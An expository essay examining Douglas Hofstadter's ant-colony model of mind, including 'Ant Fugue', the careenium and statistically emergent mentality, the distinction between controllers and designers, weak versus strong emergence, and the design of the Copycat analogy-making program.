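# Purpose without a planner: Hofstadter's ant-colony model of mind and how far it fits machine learning

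## The question and the ideas it rests on

An ant colony is a family of insects, usually one or more queens and their many daughters, that lives and works together. The workers gather food, dig and repair the nest, raise the young, and sometimes carry the whole brood to a new site. No ant directs this work. The queen lays eggs but gives no orders, and each worker responds to what she meets, such as a scent on the ground, the touch of another ant's antennae, or a gap in a wall. Yet the colony as a whole behaves much as an animal with aims would, for example by reopening a tunnel after it collapses.

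The colony may really pursue food and shelter, even though no ant has a plan for the colony. Or there may only be ants following local rules, and a human onlooker who finds it convenient to talk about aims. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter illustrated the first possibility in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, mathematics and self-reference. In one of its dialogues, "Ant Fugue", an anteater converses with a colony, though not with its ants. The colony's knowledge and aims lie in statistics, namely how many ants of each kind are in each place and which groups of ants set off which others. Hofstadter offered the colony as a model of the brain, with neurons in the place of ants.

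Hofstadter went on to build a research career on the idea. Indiana University's *Douglas Hofstadter* page lists him as Distinguished Professor of Cognitive Science and director of the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition, a research group that describes thinking as a "churning, swarming activity" and contrasts it with the step-by-step application of precise rules to symbols. The question also extends beyond ants and brains. In *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, once Hofstadter's doctoral student, grouped ant colonies and brains with immune systems, economies and ecologies. In each, many simple agents follow local rules without any picture of the whole, and together they produce coordinated behaviour.

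### Two meanings of "central programmer"

The claim that a colony has "no central programmer" conflates having no central controller with having no designer. A central controller is a part of the system that directs the other parts while the system runs. It would have to gather information from the whole system, choose a course of action and send out instructions. An ant colony has no such part. A designer is whoever or whatever set the rules beforehand, which could be a human programmer, natural selection or the training process that shapes a neural network.

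A system can have a designer and still lack a controller. When traffic lights run on fixed timers, an engineer has chosen the timings, but nobody directs the lights from minute to minute. In *The Copycat Project*, a memo written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hofstadter (1984) drew on the living cell. Enzymes drift at random, bind to whatever molecules fit them, and join, alter or split those molecules. What one enzyme makes becomes raw material for the next. The cell has no "Director General", in Hofstadter's phrase, to send each piece to its place, but its stock of enzymes still adjusts to its needs because enzymes also make and destroy other enzymes. Hofstadter used the cell as a pattern for software. A programmer had written every small piece of code in his programs, but no part of them planned the whole computation.

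People disagree about whether an ant colony has a designer. Natural selection set the ants' rules, in the sense that colonies whose workers responded in useful ways left more daughter colonies. Some philosophers hold that this history is enough to give the behaviour a purpose, since ants follow scent trails today because trail-following fed the colonies they descend from. Others reply that selection has no foresight or aims, so calling it a designer is a figure of speech. The broad definition above counts natural selection as a designer but leaves open whether rules that arise this way have any purpose.

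Neglecting the distinction can make an argument look stronger than it is. *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* (2026) compares ant colonies with random forests, a standard machine-learning method in which many decision trees, each grown from a different random sample of the data, vote on an answer. The paper presents a proof that the two carry out the same abstract computation, and concludes that anyone who grants the forest a form of artificial intelligence must grant the colony a natural form of it. It calls what they share "paraintelligence", meaning rational functioning without self-aware consciousness. This conclusion depends on functionalism, the view that intelligence belongs to the algorithm and not to the material that runs it. Even a reader who accepts functionalism learns little about aims from the comparison. No tree directs the others, so the forest has no controller,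 but a person decided what the forest would predict. If the forest has a goal, that person is the obvious source of it, and no such person set a goal for the colony.

### Levels of description and coarse-graining

A level of description is a choice of units. The entomologists Bert Hölldobler and E. O. Wilson set out several for ants in *The Ants Chapter 9*, part of their standard textbook. A colony may occupy several nests; each nest holds castes, which are groups of workers that differ in build or in the work they do; each caste consists of individual ants; and an ant consists of organs, tissues and cells. The levels reflect differences in interaction, because the parts within a unit interact more strongly with one another than separate units do. Ants in the same nest, for example, affect each other from minute to minute, and ants in different nests much less. A higher level doesn't have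 to control the one below it. Many hierarchies, such as an army, do have someone in charge at the top, but an ant doesn't direct the cells it is made of.

Moving up a level requires discarding information, and the skill is in choosing what to discard. Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables with a few summary ones that still predict what happens. For example, a litre of air holds more than 10^22 molecules, far too many for anyone to list each one's position and velocity. But pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict what the air will do when someone heats or squeezes it.

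Suppose an ant colony has 1,000 workers, each either out foraging or inside the nest. Describing the colony ant by ant allows 2^1000 possible arrangements, a number with about 300 digits. Recording only how many ants are out leaves 1,001 possibilities. This colony-level summary is good if we can use it, along with some facts about food and weather, to predict how many ants will be out an hour from now, regardless of which ants are out now. But if that number depends mainly on whether one particular experienced ant is out, the summary is bad, however simple it is. So whether a higher-level description is useful is partly a factual question that we can test.

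Hofstadter discussed this as "chunking" in Chapter X of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and acknowledged that a chunked description is usually less exact than the detailed one it replaces. People can't predict what their friends will do by thinking about atoms, but they can do it fairly well by thinking about moods and habits, although those predictions are only probable.

### The number that is not in the program

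The same chapter makes much of its argument through an anecdote. Hofstadter was using a time-sharing computer, which served many people at separate terminals by giving each a slice of its time in turn. Two of its systems programmers told him that it could handle up to about 35 users comfortably. Around that number, the response time rose so sharply that users might as well go home. Hofstadter joked that the programmers should find where the operating system stored the number 35 and change it to 60.

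The 35 results from how the whole system fits together and isn't stored in any one place. Hofstadter calls this an "epiphenomenon". He compared it with a sprinter's time of 9.3 seconds for 100 yards, which can be measured and reproduced but isn't stored anywhere in the runner's body.

A simplified calculation (a textbook one, not Hofstadter's) shows where such a number can come from. Let each user's command need S seconds of the processor's time, and let each user think for Z seconds between receiving one answer and sending the next command. With N users who each wait R seconds for an answer, commands arrive at a rate of N/(Z + R) per second. The processor can finish at most 1/S per second. The first rate cannot stay above the second, and it follows that

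R ≥ N × S − Z.

The wait also cannot be shorter than S, the time that the work itself takes. While N is small this second limit is the one that matters, and extra users need cost nothing. The first limit takes over at

N* = (Z + S)/S.

If the processing time S is one second and the thinking time Z is 34 seconds, N* is 35, which is the value of neither S nor Z. Up to 35 users, the wait can be as short as one second. With 45 users it is at least 11 seconds, and with 60 at least 26. The bend still appears in a real machine, but it is less clean because commands that happen to arrive together form queues well before the limit, and a machine short of memory wastes further time moving users' work to and from disk.

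Changing the quantities in the formula moves the threshold. A processor twice as fast would raise it to 69. Some of these quantities depend on the users rather than the computer. If the users thought for only 19 seconds between commands, the threshold would fall to 20 without any change to the software. Someone who understood every line of the operating system but knew nothing about the users therefore could not work out the threshold.

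On a different machine, an administrator might have written a rule that refuses the thirty-sixth person who tries to log in. The joke would be sound advice there, because the number would be in a file that anyone could edit. From a terminal the two machines might seem much alike, since both serve 35 people well and the next one badly. The difference becomes clear when someone tries to change the limit. Much of the disagreement about goals in minds and machines is over which machine is the better comparison.

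Nobody supposes that the computer was trying to serve 35 people. When the load passed the threshold, the response time rose and nothing in the machine worked to bring it down again, whereas ants do reopen a blocked tunnel. The example does show that a system can have a definite, repeatable property that exists only in the aggregate, even when a programmer has written every line of the system. A purpose could be a property of this sort, but it takes further argument to show that a colony or a brain has one.

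### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers call a property of a whole "emergent" when it appears at a higher level of description and none of the parts has it alone. A weakly emergent property follows from the parts, their arrangement and their surroundings, but becomes visible only at the higher level. The 35-user threshold is weakly emergent because someone who knew the program, the hardware and the users' habits could find it by calculation or by running the system. The parts would not determine a strongly emergent property. Two systems could match in every lower-level detail and still differ at the higher level, because the whole adds powers of its own. The philosopher David Chalmers, who drew the contrast in similar terms in 2006, thought consciousness was the only clear case of strong emergence.

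Biologists often use the word in another way. *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017) reserves "emergent cognition" for groups whose collective processes go *qualitatively* beyond what any member can do, as opposed to groups that merely amplify their members' abilities. It compares this to a solid turning into a liquid after a slight change in temperature. Physicists explain even this dramatic change through the forces between particles, so in the philosophers' terms it is still weak emergence. A colony might likewise solve problems that defeat every ant in it, even though the ants and their surroundings determine everything it can do. A large gap between the abilities of the group and those of its members is therefore not evidence for strong emergence.

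Hofstadter's colony needs only the weak kind. The ants' rules and positions determine everything that happens in it. He claims that someone who describes only ants will miss the pattern that explains what the colony does, much as someone who tracks only molecules will miss the temperature. This claim is modest about what exists but ambitious about explanation, and critics can object to it in two ways. Some will say that a pattern fully determined by the ants has no effects of its own. Others will say that "it follows from the parts" is an empty assurance until somebody carries out the derivation. On this second point, *Almost-anywhere Theories. Reductionism and Universality of Emergence* (2009) reports a result from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky that, within the traditional mathematics of neural networks, one could derive the symbolic structures of thought from neuron-level processes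 only in a few extremely simplified cases. The paper's own remedy is a quantum field theory of the brain, which is a minority view. The difficulty it reports does not depend on that remedy, but it concerns only derivation and does not show that minds have powers that neurons leave undetermined.

### "Statistically emergent mentality"

Hofstadter's position is usually labelled "statistically emergent mentality", a term that came a few years after his ant-colony model. In 1982 he published two essays against the idea that thought runs under strict control from the top. One, in the journal *Synthese*, was a dialogue about a frictionless table of tiny marbles whose clusters come to stand for events outside the table. The other, *Artificial Intelligence* (1982), subtitled "Subcognition as Computation", was a technical report from Indiana. The label was in print by January 1984, among the key words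 of the memo that likened software to a living cell. In the memo, Hofstadter called a "statistically emergent view of mentality" the most interesting thing his project might yield, and he thanked Smolensky for helping him see the mind "as a statistical entity".

Both essays reappeared in 1985 in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas*, a collection built around his columns for *Scientific American*. The technical report became Chapter 26, now titled "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream". The dream is the idea that the laws of logic are the laws of thought. In *The Copycat Project*, a mid-1990s chapter that shares the memo's main title, Hofstadter and Mitchell cite Chapter 26 for a related phrase, "statistically emergent active symbols". An active symbol is a high-level pattern that stands for something in the world and can set off other such patterns. A similar coinage, "statistical mentalics", plays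 on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives temperature and pressure from the motions of molecules.

Hofstadter was still using the ant colony in his 1985 collection. According to *Ants and Neurons Firing* (2010), a stock trader's blog post that quotes from the collection, he based the idea on E. O. Wilson's remark about "mass communication", in which groups of ants pass each other information that no single ant could pass to another. In another passage quoted in the post, Hofstadter wrote that a single ant's action cannot be interpreted in terms of the colony's goals, and that only the statistics of many actions together "emerge as purposeful, or interpretable". A critic would distinguish between those last two terms, because a pattern can be interpreted as purposeful, as the movements of a cloud or a stock price sometimes are, without having a purpose.

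## Hofstadter's ant colony, level by level

In "Ant Fugue," Achilles, the Tortoise, the Crab and Dr. Anteater listen to a Bach fugue and argue about holism and reductionism. The Crab defends holism, the view that a whole is greater than the sum of its parts. The Anteater defends reductionism, the view that anyone who understands the parts and how they add up understands the whole. He then mentions his friend Aunt Hillary, who is an ant colony. He explains that he eats only individual ants and is on excellent terms with colonies. He works as a colony surgeon, treating colonies' nervous disorders by removing some of their ants.

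The Anteater and Aunt Hillary converse through trails. He draws lines in moist ground with a stick, and the ants follow them. A new trail then starts to form elsewhere. He likes to guess how it will continue, but is wrong more often than right. When the trail is complete, he knows what Aunt Hillary is thinking and draws his reply. Achilles supposes that some of the ants must be remarkably clever. The Anteater answers that every one of them is stupid, and the Tortoise compares them to brain cells, which nobody expects to be individually intelligent. Most of the remaining dialogue is about how stupid ants could form a colony capable of conversation. Hofstadter and Dennett (1981) reprinted the dialogue in *The Mind's I* with eleven pages of "Reflections" on it.

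### Ants and teams

Achilles objects that ants wander as they please, so they can't produce anything coherent. The Crab replies that an ant can roam, brush against other ants, pick up small objects and work on trails, but never does anything else. This makes ants reliable components. The Anteater adds "the regularity of statistics", meaning that a trail stays in place even though any one ant's path along it is hard to predict.

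A small amount of communication keeps the ants from scattering. Little groups constantly form and fall apart, and the Anteater calls the few that last teams. He says that a team lasts if it is larger than some threshold, and also that it lasts if there is something for it to do. Achilles points out that these are different explanations, but the Anteater says they are equivalent and gives food as an example. An ant that finds food tries to interest others, and the number that respond is proportional to the amount of food. A crumb counts as "nothing to do" because it attracts too few ants to pass the threshold.

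A toy calculation (an illustration, not Hofstadter's) shows how sharp such a threshold can be. Suppose that one ant finds food, and that each ant who joins the effort recruits R others on average. The expected number of ants in all, counting the finder, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + …

If R is 0.6, this sum comes to 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, so one or two other ants turn up and recruitment stops. If R is 1.6, the sum has no limit, and recruitment continues until the food or the supply of ants runs out. The tenth round alone adds 1.6^10 ants, or about 110. The threshold is R = 1. If each crumb in the pile adds 0.2 to R, the threshold is five crumbs, so the colony will ignore a pile of three and swarm over a pile of eight. No ant counts crumbs or stores the number five, just as Hofstadter's time-sharing computer did not store the number 35.

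These figures are averages, and luck matters when few ants are involved. If the number of recruits follows a Poisson distribution (the standard one for counts of independent events) with a mean of 1.6, a lone finder's effort still fails about 36% of the time. If five ants find the food independently, all five efforts fail only about 0.6% of the time, so the colony can be dependable even though individual ants are not.

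The Anteater's threshold is a group size, which requires that each ant recruit more others when its group is larger, perhaps because a stronger scent draws more followers. Suppose each ant recruits 0.2 others for every ant in the latest round. Four ants then recruit 3.2, who recruit 2, who recruit 0.8, and the group disappears. Six ants recruit 7.2, and the next three rounds bring in 10.4, 21.5 and 92.

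### Signals

The lowest-level teams carry ants with various specialities to the parts of the colony that lack them. The Anteater calls these teams signals. A signal forms when a group passes the threshold, then travels some distance through the colony and breaks up into separate ants. Achilles compares it to a wave that leaves shells and seaweed on a beach. The Anteater accepts the comparison but points out that the water in a wave rolls back to sea, while a signal consists of the ants it delivers.

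Achilles then asks how a signal knows where to stop. The Anteater answers that as the signal moves, its ants touch and smell the ants around them, and so pick up what is locally urgent, such as nursing or nest-building. The signal holds together while the local needs differ from what it can supply. Where it can help, it breaks up and its ants go to work. Suppose a signal made up of nurses passes through a well-staffed nursery and a food store, then reaches a chamber of untended larvae. The nurses stop there, and no ant has to know beforehand that the chamber exists.

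The Anteater says that the arrangement of ants in the colony determines both where a signal goes and how long it lasts, but he explains only how it dissolves. Achilles imagines the ants in a signal meandering, which would be a slow way to travel. A walker who takes each step in a random direction typically needs around 10,000 steps to get 100 steps away from the start. A colony that relied on wandering alone would therefore respond quickly only to nearby needs. To do better, it would need something like a scent that grows stronger towards the place in need. Such a scent would fit Hofstadter's model, but he does not include one.

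### How an arrangement of ants can hold knowledge

The caste distribution, meaning how ants of different kinds are spread through the colony at a given time, guides the signals. The signals in turn alter the distribution by moving ants from place to place. The Anteater says the distribution has to keep changing, because a fixed one would soon stop matching the colony's circumstances.

The Anteater gives his own arrival as an example. When he visits, the ants smell him, panic and start running about quite differently. He insists that he is an enemy only of the ants, not of Aunt Hillary, the colony. The new distribution of ants reflects his presence, so he describes the change as adding a piece of knowledge to the colony. Achilles doubts that a distribution of ants can be a piece of knowledge. The Anteater replies that the knowledge is visible in a description that uses larger units, but that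 someone who follows single ants will see only ants running.

Even if we divide a nest into only ten zones and record just which of four kinds of worker is most common in each, there are 4^10 possible arrangements, a little over a million, which is enough to store 20 bits of information. Having many possible arrangements isn't enough for knowledge, since a shuffled pack of cards has them too. To count as knowledge in the Anteater's sense, the arrangement must vary with circumstances, and that variation must affect what the colony does next. The panic meets both conditions if the rearranged ants then defend the nest or move the brood. Real colonies have something comparable to a caste distribution. *The Ants Chapter 9* traces much of a colony's structure to the proportion and location of individuals in each physiological state.

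A gas in a closed box is also a crowd of simple parts with reliable statistics, but its statistics hold no knowledge of this kind. A warm hand on one side of the box speeds up the nearby molecules, which collide with others and spread the extra energy until the only trace of the hand is a slightly higher temperature throughout. Which side the hand was on makes no difference to anything that happens afterwards. The gas has molecules at one level and pressure and temperature at the other, with nothing lasting in between. The colony has teams at the middle level, and they last long enough and differ enough from each other for one team's presence to alter what another does. This contrast holds for a gas that has settled down. The atmosphere, which the sun keeps stirring, does have lasting structures between the molecule and the whole, such as storms. A middle level is therefore necessary for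 the Anteater's kind of knowledge but not sufficient, since nobody thinks a storm knows anything.

### Active symbols and the colony as agent

Signals can join to form larger teams, and those teams can join still larger ones. Near the top are teams of teams that Hofstadter calls symbols. These symbols are active in that they can set off other symbols on their own, unlike letters and musical notes, which do nothing until somebody reads them.

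Hofstadter compares signals to letters, which mean nothing individually, and symbols to words, which have meaning. A person who tried to follow Dickens's *Pickwick Papers* letter by letter would miss the story, because only the words correspond to people, coaches and inns. Hofstadter places the colony's thoughts at the symbol level because that is the only level where pieces of the description match pieces of the world.

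The Anteater then compares three ways of describing the colony's state. An ant-by-ant description gives each ant's position, age and caste, but almost no idea of why the colony is in that state. A team-by-team description is shorter, but it has to include details missing from the ant-by-ant list, such as how teams relate to each other and what supply of each caste is available where. He says that summarising requires this extra complication. The symbol-level description specifies which symbols can trigger which others, and under what conditions, without mentioning the ants. Achilles finds it strange that the most illuminating account omits what seems the most important ingredient. The Anteater answers that ants are dispensable, since a brain does the same thing without any.

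Strictly speaking, the ant-by-ant description, together with the rules each ant follows, already contains the other two, because the teams and symbols are only weakly emergent. The higher descriptions add a choice of groupings.

If the symbols trigger each other, it is hard to say who is doing the thinking. When Achilles asks about this, the Anteater says that it is reasonable to treat the full system as the agent. The whole colony determines how its symbols trigger each other. As they do, the colony's state changes gradually while many of its features stay the same, and "Aunt Hillary" is the name of this whole system. She manipulates her symbols in the same sense in which Achilles manipulates his, and there is no smaller Aunt Hillary inside the colony. This removes the central controller, but it also weakens the word "manipulate", which here means only that the colony's organisation determines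 how the symbols interact.

### The dispute about purpose

A team of nurses that travels through the nest and stops where larvae need care seems to have a purpose. The Anteater says that one can call it purposeful or not. Achilles objects that it must be one or the other, but then works out both views. Each ant in the team wanders, looking for nothing in particular, until it feels like stopping. Its teammates generally feel the same, so the team breaks up without any ant having planned or looked ahead. From the colony's point of view, however, the team has responded to a message in the caste distribution, which looks very much like purposeful activity.

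The Crab doesn't think the two viewpoints are equally good. He asks what would happen if the caste distribution were random. The Anteater answers that signals would still form and dissolve, but the colony would not last long because the distribution would be meaningless. The Crab concludes that colonies survive because their caste distributions have meaning. That meaning is invisible at lower levels, so an explanation that leaves it out is weaker.

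The argument is good as far as it goes. It predicts that scrambling the ants' arrangement, without removing any ants, would kill the colony. If that is right, the colony's survival depends on how the ants are arranged as well as how many there are. But "meaning" here amounts to a useful fit between where the ants are and what the colony needs. Scrambling the gears of a clock would stop it too, and few people would conclude that the positions of the gears have meaning. The Crab also needs the claim that the arrangement keeps changing to match changing circumstances, which the Anteater has already granted him.

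The Anteater responds by changing the time scale. He says evolution has worked on ant colonies for billions of years (well over a hundred million is closer to the truth), keeping a few mechanisms and discarding most. In a film of this process, sped up a billion times, the mechanisms would appear as natural responses to outside pressure, like bubbles in boiling water. A bubble of any size exists because of what the molecules do, and no one looks for purpose in it. Similarly, when viewed over a long enough period, the colony no longer seems to have meaning or purpose.

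Achilles asks how the Anteater can then claim to talk with Aunt Hillary. The Anteater denies being inconsistent. He finds it hard to keep such a vast time scale in mind, and when he returns to the here and now, he goes back to using the language of purpose. He says the same happens when he thinks about his own brain, though with effort he can also view his brain as having no meaning.

The admission about his own brain limits the argument. If a long view of evolution removes purpose from colonies, it also removes it from anteaters and people, so it gives no reason to treat colonies as a special case. The comparison with bubbles is also weak, because a bubble forms in hot water whether or not it does anything useful, whereas trail-following persists in ants because it brought food to the colonies that had it. That difference holds even if the ants' history doesn't amount to a purpose. An explanation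 of how a mechanism arose also doesn't compete with an explanation of what it does now, so the Crab and the Anteater could both be right.

In their "Reflections", Hofstadter and Dennett separate two issues that the characters run together: whether to explain a whole by its parts or the parts by the whole, and whether to explain an event by what came before it or by the goal it leads to. They call whole-first, goal-first explanation "soulism" and the opposite combination "mechanism". Other cases are mixed. People naturally explain a thermostat by a goal, although its behaviour follows plainly from a few parts. They naturally describe a traffic jam as a whole, because it can creep backwards along a road while every car in it drives forwards, yet the jam has no goal. The Crab tries to show that the colony level is indispensable, but that alone would not show that the colony has purposes.

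### The colony that died while its ants lived

The Anteater says that Aunt Hillary's ants once formed a different colony, Johant Sebastiant Fermant, whose name puns on Bach and the mathematician Fermat. One hot summer day, a freak thunderstorm drenched the colony. Every ant survived by climbing onto floating sticks and logs, but when the water went down, the caste distribution was gone and the ants could not restore it. The Anteater put out sugar and cheese in the hope that Fermant would reappear, but he never did. Over the next few months, the same ants slowly regrouped into a new organisation, Aunt Hillary. When the Crab asks whether she has any of Fermant's traits, the Anteater replies that he has found none and sees no reason why he should. He describes her as a new sum of the old parts, and not more than their sum.

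Conversely, Aunt Hillary has remained Aunt Hillary since the flood, although some of the older ants have died and others have replaced them. Hofstadter thus makes the survival of the colony's mind depend on the continuity of its organisation, not of the individual ants. This is compatible with the claim that the ants determine everything about the colony, because the flood changed their positions and relations, though not their number.

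Hofstadter made up the story, so it isn't evidence, and it assumes that Fermant's entire mind was in the arrangement of his ants. He dies because nothing in the ants themselves allowed them to rebuild that arrangement. Brains seem to work differently. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and such patients usually wake with their memories. Their long-term memories must therefore have been stored in something more durable than the pattern of firing. Neuroscientists think this is mainly the connections between neurons. Hofstadter's caste distribution has to serve as both the colony's passing thoughts and its permanent memory. A more faithful model of the brain would separate the two. For instance, the ants could keep lasting preferences about where to work and whom to work with, which might have let the colony survive the flood.

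### A brain with no manipulator of symbols

In the 1982 technical report that became "Waking Up from the Boolean Dream", Hofstadter used the ants in an argument about artificial intelligence. The subtitle, "Subcognition as Computation", plays on "Cognition as Computation", the slogan that the researcher Avron Barr had used as the subtitle of his account of the field. Hofstadter accepted that neurons, or very small pieces of a program, might compute, but he denied that thought itself, at the level where people have ideas and put them into words, consists of computation on those ideas.

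Hofstadter's main target was the view that a mind works by manipulating symbols. In the programs of the time, a symbol was a passive token in a computer's memory, and a separate program read it, compared it with others and moved it around according to rules. He argued that the brain has no such separate program: "There is no central manipulator, no central program." In his account, there are only patterns of neural firing that trigger other patterns, as teams of ants trigger other teams. The brain is the medium in which the symbols set each other off, and he even wrote that our symbols manipulate us.

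One of Hofstadter's reasons was his view that everything of interest in cognition happens in under 100 milliseconds. He was reversing a remark by Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, that everything of interest happens above that level, which is roughly the time it takes to recognise one's mother. Recognising a face feels like a single step, but a program that starts with the face already labelled "mother" has skipped the hard part. Hofstadter also argued from introspection that people cannot decide what they will think of next and find their thoughts arriving unbidden.

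The argument from time has held up better than the one from introspection. Programs that were given ready-made concepts did prove bad at perception. But the feeling that thoughts arrive unbidden is weak evidence of what produces them. A person using a computer sees windows open and close but doesn't see the scheduler, a central program that decides which task runs next. The denial of a central manipulator is a claim about brains, and the evidence from brains is mixed. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, can leave someone's perception and speech intact while badly disrupting their ability to plan and to stick to a task. Many neuroscientists describe this region as controlling others. Hofstadter could reply that a team with wide influence is still a team, made of neurons that plan nothing. He would then keep his account of how a controller would be built, but partly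 give up his claim that the brain has none.

In a New York Times article from the early 1980s, reposted in a forum thread called *The man who would teach machines to think*, Hofstadter complained that artificial intelligence research was imitating logic and deduction and neglecting subcognition. He said the field would have to be "stood on its head" and become wholly bottom-up. Allen Newell and Simon, whose view of symbols he was attacking, disagreed.

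### The careenium

An ant is an animal with its own nervous system, so a sceptic could suspect that the colony's apparent purposes come from its ants. Hofstadter removed the animals from the model in *Who shoves whom around inside the careenium?* (1982). The title alludes to the neuroscientist Roger Sperry, whose 1965 essay on mind and brain Hofstadter cites. Sperry asked which forces push which others around inside the cranium, and answered that ideas push neurons around at least as much as neurons push ideas.

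The careenium is a frictionless billiard table on which a huge number of tiny marbles careen about for ever, bouncing off each other and the walls. Years later, Hofstadter returned to the model in *I Am a Strange Loop* and named its parts. The marbles are "simms", short for small interacting magnetic marbles. Simms that meet slowly enough stick together, and over time they form large clusters called "simmballs", which may contain thousands or millions of simms. A simmball keeps losing a few simms at its edge and gaining others, but it barely moves, while the loose simms dart about between the clusters.

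The walls of the table are flexible. When something touches the outside, or even a breeze blows on it, the wall bends inwards a little and changes the paths of the simms that strike it there. These changes eventually shift the nearby simmballs. Hofstadter supposes that one simmball always reacts in the same way to breezes, another to sharp blows, and so on. The arrangement of simmballs then records what has happened outside, much as the caste distribution recorded the Anteater's arrival.

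An observer can watch the table in two ways. At the scale and speed of the simms, the simmballs are big, nearly motionless obstacles, and everything that happens is one simm hitting another. If the observer steps back and speeds up the film, the simms blur into a uniform grey, and the simmballs begin to drift and react to one another, so that one seems to set another moving. At this scale, the observer would naturally explain events in terms of breezes, blows and the simmballs that stand for them, without mentioning simms. Hofstadter says that who shoves whom around depends on which of these two views one takes.

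Hofstadter's best answer to critics who say the speeded-up film shows only an appearance is another thought experiment from the 2007 book. Their objection is that the impacts of simms account for all of the simmballs' motion, which leaves the simmballs nothing to do. The thought experiment involves a computer made of dominoes that spring back up after they fall, set up to test whether 641 has any divisors. One stretch of dominoes falls only if the machine finds a divisor. An observer asks why a certain domino in that stretch never falls. "Because the domino before it never falls" is true but explains very little. "Because 641 is prime" is also true, and the observer can use it to predict what would happen with another number, or in a machine that ran the same test with a different layout of dominoes.

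The example supports a claim about explanation, but it is less clear that it supports one about causes. The fact that 641 is prime does not push any dominoes. It is relevant to how they fall only because an engineer laid them out so that their falling would follow the arithmetic. The careenium has no engineer to arrange its clusters so that one reliably responds to breezes, and Hofstadter simply asks us to suppose that one does.

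### What the model takes for granted

That supposition hides the largest gap in the ant model too. Hofstadter describes how a team might form, travel and dissolve, and he gives local rules that could produce much of this. He also says that certain high-level teams are symbols, which stand for things in the world, but he gives no rules or other mechanism by which a team comes to stand for one thing and not another.

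The Anteater's visits show why it is hard to tell what a pattern in the colony represents. Suppose some pattern of teams appears whenever he arrives. It might stand for the Anteater, his smell, danger, or just the ants' own running about. These all occur together, so the pattern's timing does not settle which of them it represents. A stricter test would be whether the pattern can also become active while he is away and help with something useful, such as preparing for his next visit. People often think about absent friends, and Aunt Hillary presumably does too, but the dialogue does not show how the ants would make this possible.

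Learning is also missing. The symbols are supposed to trigger each other so that one thought leads to a relevant next one. Natural selection might set some of these connections over many generations, but a colony could not learn the topics of last week's conversation that way. That would require a lasting change in the colony during its lifetime.

The Anteater is the only character who can read the trails, and he says they are witty. Nobody in the dialogue checks his readings. He is usually wrong about how a trail will continue, which suggests that he is not simply projecting his own thoughts onto the trails. But people are also often wrong about how a cloud will move, so his mistakes are only weak evidence that the trails have meaning. A fair test would need a second reader who had not seen the Anteater's translation.

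No real ant colony converses, and none is known to have symbols in Hofstadter's sense. Numbers may be part of the reason. The largest leafcutter colonies have several million workers, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which also signal to each other far faster than an ant can walk. "Ant Fugue" makes it easier to see how a system could have thoughts that none of its parts have, but it cannot show that local rules would produce them. Testing that requires writing the rules down and running them, as Hofstadter set out to do with the program Copycat.

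## Two programs built on the ant-colony idea

Copycat is a program that solves analogy puzzles about strings of letters. Hofstadter began the project in 1983, and he and Mitchell developed it over the next decade. For example, if abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to? Most people see the first change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Doing this literally to iijjkk gives iijjkl, which splits up the two k's, and most people prefer iijjll. They have replaced the idea of a letter with the idea of a group of letters. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this a slippage, and they wrote Copycat to model how slippages happen.

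The puzzles' world is deliberately tiny. The program has the 26 letters and each letter's neighbours in the alphabet. It has no information about words, sounds or shapes, and it rarely counts past three. The alphabet isn't circular, so z has no successor. Hofstadter and Mitchell intend "successor" to represent any relation, such as "neighbour of" or "employed by".

They also compare the program to a swarm of ants and contrast it with the military hierarchy that programmers more often copied when they wanted software to pursue goals. Researchers on a later project at the Santa Fe Institute call Copycat's design the "active symbol architecture", after Hofstadter's active symbols in the brain. Unlike "Ant Fugue", the program had to spell out every rule its ants follow.

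### The parts of the program

Copycat builds its interpretation of a puzzle in the Workspace. At first, the Workspace holds only the three strings, with each letter's type recorded and the letters at the ends marked. Copycat then adds structures that connect the letters. Bonds link neighbours, such as a and its successor b. Groups collect bonded letters, such as kk. Bridges pair parts of different strings that play the same role. A rival structure can later replace any of these.

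The Slipnet is a network of about 60 concepts, including the letters, "successor", "leftmost", "group" and "opposite". A concept's activation jumps when a codelet finds an instance of the concept in the Workspace, spreads to related concepts and then decays. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can slip into the other. Link lengths change during a run because links carry labels that are themselves concepts. For example, "opposite" labels both the link between left and right and the link between successor and predecessor. When "opposite" becomes active, both links shrink, so one reversal makes another more likely.

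Codelets do all the building and demolition. Each is a piece of code that performs one small step. A scout codelet might estimate how promising a bond between two letters would be, and an effector codelet might then build it. Codelets wait in a pool called the Coderack, and each has an urgency that sets its chance of running next. Some codelets look for relations of any kind. Active concepts in the Slipnet add codelets that look for more instances of those concepts.

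The program draws codelets by a lottery weighted by urgency, so each line of inquiry gets a share of the work in proportion to the total urgency of its codelets. Suppose the pool holds 90 codelets with an urgency of 1 and two with an urgency of 5. The two urgent codelets together have a 10% chance of supplying the next step. If the program always ran the most urgent codelet instead, and new urgent ones kept arriving, the other 90 would never run, although they hold 90% of the total urgency.

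The fourth part, the temperature, is a number from 100 down to 0 that sets how random the program's choices are. It is high when the Workspace contains little structure, or structures that fit together badly, and it falls as a coherent reading forms. Suppose one letter has twice the pull of another on a codelet's attention, and the program raises each pull to some power, then chooses between the letters at random with odds given by the results. With a power of 1, the odds are 2 to 1. A power of 0.1, for a high temperature, makes them nearly even, at 1.07 to 1, while a power of 5, for a low temperature, makes them 32 to 1. Copycat's own formulas differ but have the same effect, so early choices are close to random and later ones nearly always favour the stronger option.

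### From iijjkk to iijjll

In outline, a run that ends in iijjll starts with the temperature at 100 and a Coderack holding only codelets that look for any sort of similarity. One of them finds the two k's. Copycat builds bonds between identical letters faster than other bonds, so the k's soon form a group. The group activates "sameness" in the Slipnet, which adds codelets that look for more identical neighbours, and ii and jj become groups too.

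Meanwhile, other codelets bond a to b and b to c as successors. The concept "successor" becomes active and sends codelets to look for the same relation in iijjkk, and they find it between the three pairs. Codelets can then combine the pairs into one higher-level group that spans the whole string, as the lecture notes *Overview of Copycat* describe. Another codelet writes a rule for the change from abc to abd by filling in the blanks in "Replace … by …". The usual result is "Replace the rightmost letter by its successor".

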